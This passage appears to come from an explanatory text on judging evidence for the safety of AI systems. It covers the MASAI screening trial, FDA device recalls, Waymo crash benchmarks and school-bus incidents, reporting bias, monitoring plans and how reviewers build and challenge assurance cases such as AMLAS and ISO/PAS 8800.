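These studies measured how well the model identifies patients, so they cannot show whether its alerts saved anyone. A randomised trial can measure outcomes directly. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the highest-scoring mammograms, and one read the rest.

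*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's protocol allowed the rate to be at most 20% higher with AI than without it.

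There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its criterion, a margin of 20%, because the whole interval lies below 1.20. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. A 20% margin allows about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, and whether that is acceptable in return for less work for radiologists is a value judgement.

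Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the extra detections, since sensitivity with AI would still have been 78% if both groups had had 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused illness later, but others might never have.

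The result also comes from only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1, which gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%. The update may help radiologists sort mammograms, but there is little reason to expect it to lead to fewer interval cancers than in the trial.

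### Recalls of medical devices

Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market without a trial of this kind. Nearly all use the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires equivalence to an older product but not prospective tests on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls.

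Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled at least once by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recall events in total, including 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of all the recall events, 43% came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

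A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found weaker evidence. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with no information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with published studies, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers conclude that missing information is associated with a higher chance of recall, which is more than this result supports.

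Recalls are also an indirect measure of danger, because somebody first has to notice the fault. People are more likely to notice a fault in a device used in a thousand hospitals than in an equally faulty device used in ten. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study also leaves out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. If the maker of the X-ray tool corrected a dangerous model in a routine update, the study would not record the problem.

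### Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers need mileage to calculate a crash rate. Waymo is the only American driverless-car company that publishes its mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's own list. It covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles driven up to June 2026.

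| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the company's percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes and treat the human rates as exact.

The human benchmark is the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the same counties, excluding motorways, divided by the miles people drive there. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes the miles driven by both. Counting that collision once would make people look nearly twice as safe. US figures for 2022 are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed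 vehicles per million miles.

The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and lists it as "unknown" until the report arrives. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare to judge separately. Serious injuries are common enough to give a clear result in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars had two such crashes and human drivers would have had about 32. They are still too rare in cities where the cars have driven little. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none, since $e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$. The comparison also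 excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The reduction varied widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (15 against 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Those 88 rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. According to Streetsblog USA's (2026) report on the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers therefore probably caused most of the 88 by running into a Waymo. A failure-mode analyst would want to know whether the Waymo cars had braked unexpectedly.

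The totals also combine every software version since the service began. Waymo defends this by saying that smaller groups give wider intervals. But *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the cars drove about 100 million miles in the next six months. Human drivers would have had roughly 20 serious crashes over that distance, which is enough to compare recent versions separately.

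#### Disputes about the benchmark

The IIHS study, the independent comparison mentioned earlier, found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers started with 736 crash reports from several companies and kept the 22% they judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was lower than people's by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

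Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes over a longer period. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain the city's low figure in the IIHS study. If fewer minor crashes there reach police records, human drivers look safer than they are.

Streetsblog USA also calls the human standard "way too low". Waymo replies that a comparison with all drivers shows how its cars change current safety. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo uses a model of such a driver only when it evaluates its cars before release. The reply is fair, but it does not show whether the cars meet the "careful and competent" standard in Britain's draft rules.

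The age of human drivers' cars seems to explain little of Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which often have more safety features. Trips without passengers to injure probably don't explain the difference either, since airbags deploy even in empty cars, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

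### Stopped school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around such a bus. In December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). A software defect could make a car pass a stopped bus after first slowing or stopping for it (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo told the regulator that it had corrected the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025.

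On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into whether Waymo's correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. The query is not a finding against the company. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator has not published the total number of incidents.

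These incidents do not appear in the crash figures. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury count, and its miles lower the crash rate. Failure-mode analysis can identify the danger before a crash. One of STPA's standard questions is what happens if a command stops too soon. If the command "stay stopped" ends too soon behind a school bus, the car could hit a child. Waymo's engineers may well have asked this question, but listing a failure doesn't guarantee that the software avoids it.

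The published numbers do not show whether the correction reduced the failure rate. Waymo's mileage grew so fast in 2026 that most incidents could have occurred after the correction even if the rate per mile had dropped somewhat. A better denominator than mileage would be the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which is close to zero in the school holidays. The absence of citations since March is weak evidence of improvement, because a citation requires a camera or a police officer in the right place. The later incidents show that the correction did not eliminate the behaviour, whatever their cause.

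### How missing reports bias a comparison

Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be the share of the new system's harms that reach the record, and $r_{\text{old}}$ the share for the system it replaces. Then

$$\text{recorded risk ratio} = \text{true risk ratio} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{old}}}.$$

The ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is correct only if both kinds of crash are reported equally well. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without a correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles against Waymo's 0.67, a reduction of 74%. Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68 to correct for this, which raises it to 3.77 and the reduction to 82%. The correction changes little here because the gap is so wide. But for a car with a true risk ratio of 0.8, the same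 under-reporting would give a recorded ratio of 1.18, making the car look more dangerous than human drivers when it is safer. Waymo has no estimate of under-reporting for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so it does not correct those rates, and the reductions it reports for them may be too small.

Hospitals are more likely to have the opposite bias. The five hospitals with the X-ray tool can tolerate 25 misses a year among 500 untreated collapsed lungs. Suppose the tool misses 40 but staff record only 15, because nobody connects the other patients' later illness with an unflagged X-ray. The tool then appears well within its target. More years of such data would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. The missing reports could also lead developers to the wrong failure mode, because small collapsed lungs are harder both for a tool to detect and for staff to notice.

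A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. Self-driving companies once had to file a report even when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment that took effect in 2025 raised the damage threshold for reporting, which would have reduced the number of reported crashes even if the cars had driven exactly as before.

### What monitoring has to record

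Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a matching count of opportunities for failure. American rules require companies to report automated-vehicle crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This can show that rear-end crashes make up an unusually large share of a company's crashes, but not whether the company crashes often. Even when mileage is available, it may not match the incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million miles but notes that the miles come only from California and the incidents from several places. For the X-ray tool, the hospitals should count untreated collapsed lungs separately for patients who are upright and patients who are lying down.

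The record also has to identify the type of failure, as the worksheet does, and include near misses. In the original example, the tool missed 24 collapsed lungs a year at one hospital, ward doctors recognised 18 of them, and serious harm followed once in two years. If the hospital records only serious harm, it learns almost nothing for years. By recording the 18 near misses as well, it can check the safety argument's assumption that ward doctors notice three in four missed cases. One year's data are compatible with a true share anywhere from 53% to 90%, but a falling share over several years would suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the flags.

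Someone has to establish the correct diagnosis without the tool. If radiologists see its flags before they read an image, they may agree with its mistakes, much as sepsis alerts can influence whether doctors diagnose sepsis. The hospitals could ask another radiologist to reread a sample of X-rays without the flags. The sample has to be large, because 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged X-rays would contain only two or three collapsed lungs that the tool missed.

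The hospitals also need to agree in advance how they will act on the results. For a year with 500 untreated cases, they could decide that 16 or fewer misses confirm the 95% sensitivity target and that 34 or more refute it, each at 95% confidence. A result in between would leave the claim unproven. They should also settle in the plan whether the tool stays in use while the claim is unproven, so that the decision doesn't depend on how much the staff have come to like it.

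A year is a long time to wait to find out that an update has made the tool much worse. A quarterly check with an alarm set at seven misses among 125 cases would detect this sooner.

| True miss rate | Chance of an alarm in one quarter |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 3% |
| 5% | 43% |
| 10% | 97% |

Even the tool that misses only 2.4% has about a 48% chance of setting off at least one false alarm over five years. The hospitals should therefore investigate first, with the four-hour limit on waiting still in force, and can switch the tool off if they find a real fault. For some failures, they should not wait for a seventh case. For example, if their safety argument assumes that the tool never confuses two patients' images, they should reopen the argument after one confirmed mix-up.

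## Putting the evidence into an assurance case and judging it

The five hospitals now have a limit on harm, a failure-mode worksheet, test results and a monitoring plan. An assurance case connects them in one written argument, so a reviewer can see which conclusion each piece of evidence supports and what else must be true for that conclusion to follow.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, and *evidence* is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an *argument* as the rule that links evidence to a claim. Most claims about safety are too broad to test directly, so the people writing the assurance case divide them into *sub-claims*. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*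 (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a tree with the safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. Each branching point is a reasoning step, which may hold only under certain *assumptions*.

One branch of the tree for the X-ray tool supports the claim that missed collapsed lungs lead to at most one serious harm a year:

- The five hospitals see at most 500 untreated collapsed lungs a year (evidence: their records).
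- The tool misses at most 5% of them (evidence: a test with no more than five misses in 208 cases).
- At most 4% of untreated patients come to serious harm if their X-ray goes unflagged (evidence: a review of past delays).
- Assumption: the patients the tool misses are no more vulnerable than those in the review.

The reasoning step multiplies three numbers: 500 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1. If the tool missed mainly frail patients, all three sub-claims could be true and the conclusion could still be false.

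Sub-claims can combine in different ways. The overall limit of five serious harms a year holds only if the claims about misses, false flags and unlisted failures are all true, but a missed patient avoids harm if either a ward doctor notices the symptoms or the four-hour limit brings the X-ray to a radiologist in time. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual diagrams leave readers to work out which kind of combination the writers meant. These diagrams use the Goal Structuring Notation, in which a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution".

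### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to help developers build such an argument alongside a model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it as guidance, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it with a worked example. Each stage of AMLAS has an outline argument with blanks for developers to fill in.

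| Stage | What the developers argue | Main evidence | For the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in a described setting | Descriptions of the system and its environment | Radiologists still read every image |
| Requirements | Measurable targets capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation | Sensitivity in untreated patients, instead of accuracy |
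| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Collection log and data checks | Enough patients lying down; labels checked against CT |
| Learning | The choice of model and training is suitable | Development log and internal tests | Why the developers chose this version out of twenty |
| Verification | The model meets its targets on independent data | Test results | At most five misses in 208 new cases |
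| Deployment | It still meets them in the working system | Integration tests and monitoring | Flags arrive within two minutes |

The first stage assumes that someone has already identified the right safety requirements for the component. AMLAS does not support that assumption, so the hospitals need a wider safety case for the reading room and the wards. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer-screening tool, whose requirements depend on how closely a clinician checks its output. The wider case also has to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine.

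Requirements can turn out to be incomplete after release. Developers applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, but clinical use revealed hazards that the design team had not listed. In one, the tool correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue. Paterson and colleagues report that this led the team to revisit its hazard analysis.

According to Wolny and colleagues, Kläs and colleagues proposed their own structure, with its two acceptance criteria, partly because AMLAS divides a claim of "sufficient" safety into claims that depend on one another. For example, a reviewer cannot judge whether the X-ray tool's training data are sufficient without knowing how well the resulting model performs, so approving the data and the model separately may establish very little. Paterson and colleagues themselves list as open questions how to define precise safety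 metrics and how to justify data requirements.

### The stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The British standards body BSI published a worked example of its use, Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. The example covers a traffic-sign detector, from the vehicle's hazards to the detector's test results.

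The example starts with a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but does not give the figure. Engineers use this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections and keep position errors within 1.2 metres. The developers then replace all three with a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them. The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to signs.

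The chain is easy to follow, so its weak links are easy to find. If all of a detector's detections are correct and well placed, its average precision equals the share of signs it finds. A detector that finds only 90% of the stop signs in the test images can therefore meet the target of 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. The 95% requirement is also weak because it applies to frames. A detector that never recognises one stop sign in 20 but detects the others in every frame would meet it.

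The check on position should show that a detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit will also fail the score, since otherwise a detector could pass the test and still misplace signs. Hawkins instead proposes showing the converse, that a placement bad enough to fail the score also breaks the limit, which does not rule this out.

The data raise further doubts. The developers collected about 52,000 images in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain. They removed signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. They also require images of every viable combination of conditions, and the listed ranges allow up to 1,728 combinations. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30, fewer than the 43 classes of sign they would have to cover. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images, so a reviewer would want evidence that the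 detector responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

In the final test, the detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. To interpret this, a reviewer needs to know how far a driver could see at that level. The test is also meant to show that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent human driver, but the example includes no human results. Hawkins presents the example as one pass through a process that developers would normally repeat, and mentions that one possible outcome is to limit the fog in which the car may drive.

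### Following one worksheet row through the argument

The hospital team's worksheet includes the failure "no flag, patient without a chest drain". Each entry in that row belongs in the assurance case.

| Worksheet entry | What it determines | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode: no flag on an untreated collapsed lung | The metric: the miss rate in untreated patients, at most 5% | At most five misses in 208 cases |
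| Suspected cause: the model recognises drains | The test conditions: X-rays without drains, and X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung | Labels that record every drain |
| Control: ward doctors watch for symptoms | A separate claim: they notice at least three in four missed cases | Records of near misses |
| Risk that remains | An entry in the residual-risk summary: up to 25 misses and one serious harm a year | The calculation and its assumptions |

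The X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung come from patients whose drain is still in place after their lung has expanded again. If the tool flags most of them, it is probably responding to the drain. The hospitals would then know what to correct, which they could not learn from a high miss rate alone.

The claim about ward doctors is harder to support. With only one year of data on near misses, the share they notice could be as low as 53%. About 7.5% of missed untreated patients would then come to serious harm instead of 4%, and 25 misses would lead to 1.9 serious harms a year, nearly twice the allowance, even though the software has met its target. The four-hour limit on waiting would reduce the figure to about 0.4, but the hospitals would then need evidence that radiologists keep to the limit at night.

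This row shows what failure-mode analysis contributes to the argument. It makes the test *relevant*, because without it the hospitals would probably have measured sensitivity in all patients, including those already treated. It also lets a reviewer check *coverage* by confirming that every row has a sub-claim or a reason for omitting one. This check covers only the listed failures, and two hospital teams that analysed the same process had only 17 of 83 failures in common. Finally, the analysis provides *traceability*, because after a change staff can go from the affected rows to the tests they have to repeat.

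The occurrence score in this row was only a placeholder. The failure-mode analysis cannot supply the failure rate, which has to come from a test or from records of use.

### How reviewers attack a case

A *defeater* is reviewers' term for a reason to doubt a case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a new test in which the tool misses 12 of 100 untreated collapsed lungs. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true, such as the discovery that all the test images came from one hospital.

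A reviewer looking for missing hazards can start from the hospital's work instead of the worksheet. For example, the server that runs the tool might stop without anyone noticing, so no X-ray gets a flag. The five hospitals see about ten untreated collapsed lungs a week, so a week-long outage would use up 40% of the 25 misses allowed for the year. No test of the model would reveal this, and none of the four worksheet rows covers it. The remedy is an alarm that sounds when the tool stops sending results.

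Evidence can be accurate but irrelevant to the claim. A useful check is to ask whether a worse result would have changed the hospitals' conclusion about the claim. Overall accuracy fails this check, so it should not be used to support the claim about misses.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that implicit assumptions can lead to false confidence, and that unstructured reviews depend heavily on who does them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a more systematic approach, in which reviewers separately examine the stated context, the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim. For the test of 208 cases, reviewers would ask whether the hospitals still treat the same mix of patients, whether the labels are right, and whether 208 cases are enough to support the stated confidence.

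Doubts also need to be recorded, or they may be forgotten between meetings. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that includes a description of the doubt, its source and the parts of the case it affects. Suppose a reviewer finds that radiologists labelled the test images without CT scans, so some collapsed lungs may be wrongly labelled "healthy". Those the tool missed would make the miss rate look too low, and those it flagged would make the false-flag rate look too high. The doubt therefore affects two branches of the argument, and correcting only the miss rate would leave the false-flag rate wrong.

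A team may not have time to resolve every doubt before release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests ranking doubts by how likely they are to be justified, how much they would weaken the argument and how much work it would take to resolve them. The hospitals can accept a small doubt, but they should record who accepted it and why.

### A risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

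Lee and colleagues give an example of statistical reasoning in a safety case. An organisation sets a risk threshold of 0.25 for a new AI system that analyses processes. The system's estimated risk score, based on testing and field data, is 0.18. Because this is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment.

The comparison means little until the organisation explains what the score measures. No hospital would use the system if 0.18 were the probability that a patient is seriously harmed, but hardly anyone would object if it were the share of reports with a spelling mistake. The score and the threshold must also use the same unit, since a risk of 0.18 per year cannot be compared with a limit of 0.25 per use.

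Suppose the score is a failure rate, and the organisation observed 18 failures in 100 representative cases. The upper 95% bound is then just above 0.25, so the test does not show that the system meets the limit. With 36 failures in 200 cases the score is still 0.18, but the bound falls to about 0.23 and the system passes.

The score could also be an average of several risks. If dangerous errors score 0.60 and minor ones 0.04, and the minor ones carry three quarters of the weight, the average is

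$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.04 = 0.18.$$

The dangerous errors are then far above 0.25, but the average does not show this. A reviewer would also ask who chose the threshold, whether they chose it before seeing the score, and what harm it permits.

Lee and colleagues use the example only to illustrate a type of reasoning. Their fuller outline for threshold-based arguments includes definitions of the metrics, a rule that the developers state in advance for combining them, a treatment of uncertainty and a justification of each threshold. An organisation that followed the outline would have answered most of these questions.

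Their longer case study shows how easily such a comparison can still go wrong. A government replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with a language model. On 200 synthetic tenders, the new pairs were inconsistent 2.8% of the time and the all-human pairs 3.0%, a difference of less than one tender. The study sets a 5% limit on the *difference* between the two processes but compares it with the new process's own rate, 2.8%. As defined, the limit would allow inconsistency to rise from 3% to 8%. Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that a decision is right, although Lee and colleagues had reason to use it because tenders have no known correct scores.

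### Can confidence in the whole case be a number?

The 95% in the hospitals' claim describes a statistical procedure. A hospital director may instead want the probability that the whole argument is right, including its assumptions and reasoning.

Herd and colleagues propose calculating such a number with *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. With $r$ observations in favour of a claim and $s$ against it, belief is usually

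$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}.$$

Eight observations in favour and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Further rules pass these opinions up the tree. In a small made-up case, complete belief in every piece of evidence gave a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because each reasoning step added a little doubt. With weaker evidence, belief in the top claim was 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. Such a calculation lets the team change one opinion at a time and see which one affects the result most.

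Barrett and colleagues found how demanding the arithmetic can be. They examined part of a safety case arguing that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each, because

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95.$$

Seven components at 95% confidence each would give only 70% overall, and reaching 95% overall would require about 99.3% for each. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% for judgements about future events, and a complete case has many more than seven components. They still recommend the exercise, because working out the numbers made them examine the argument more closely.

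The main objection is that every such method needs reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but, as *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains, people often have to supply these by judgement, so a precise total can conceal a guess. Another difficulty is that pieces of evidence may depend on each other. Suppose two tests of the X-ray tool each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. If both use the same faulty labels, it could be as high as 10%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for combining evidence assume independence, and that practitioners often violate this assumption, for example by calculating several measures from one dataset.

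Few organisations seem to have found a method that suits them for gaining confidence in an assurance case. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* and found a gap between the published methods and what practitioners need.

The hospitals have good grounds for using numbers that come from counting, such as the miss rate. An overall figure for the whole case can help the team compare two versions of the argument or find its weakest part. The hospitals shouldn't use that figure to decide whether the tool goes into use, because a different guess about one assumption could move it across any threshold they set.

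### Does writing a case encourage people to believe it?

People who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim and stop when they have enough. *CoDefeater* (2024) warns that focusing only on proving a claim can introduce this *confirmation bias*, and cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The official inquiry found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

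*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous assurance cases, accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside review is a good defence, but it usually comes late and only occasionally. The manifesto therefore recommends that the writers search for defeaters throughout the work and document the search in the case. It also describes a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false.

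A countercase for the X-ray tool might rest on two assumptions. The first is that poor labels hid some misses, so the true miss rate is 8%. The second is that ward doctors have come to rely on the flags and now overlook half of the missed cases. Misses would then seriously harm 500 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 3.2 patients a year instead of one. Adding the four harms allowed for false flags and unlisted failures gives 7.2, above the limit of five. With the four-hour limit, the harm from misses falls to about 0.6 and the total to 4.6. The hospitals therefore have a strong reason to keep the four-hour limit, even if they think the assumptions are too pessimistic.

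Barrett and colleagues recommend having people outside the developer's organisation look for flaws. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models can suggest further defeaters, though people still have to judge the suggestions. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, recommend separating the argument about risk from the argument for trusting it, which covers independent reviews and the handling of doubts. Otherwise, a long description of careful procedures can hide a gap in the explanation of how the makers control a hazard.

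These replies are sensible, but nobody has shown how well they work. Wolny and colleagues, who favour safety cases, quote an earlier judgement that the "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". They add that the same is true of many engineering methods, because good experiments are expensive. A reviewer should therefore give a case little credit for being well organised and concentrate on what is in it.

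### What a reviewer should find before accepting the claim

- A top claim that names the harm, the limit, the software version, the users and the operating environment.
- A limit that someone set and justified before the test, with the name of whoever approved it.
- A sub-claim for every serious failure mode, or a recorded reason for leaving it out, and an allowance for failures that nobody listed.
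- Test results that measure the dangerous error itself, on independent cases, with enough of them for the stated confidence.
- Separate evidence for every human or technical control that the calculation relies on.
- A list of assumptions, each with a person who checks it and a result that would reopen the case.
- A record of the doubts that reviewers raised, including those still open and who accepted them.
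- A residual-risk summary that states how much harm remains and which patients bear it.
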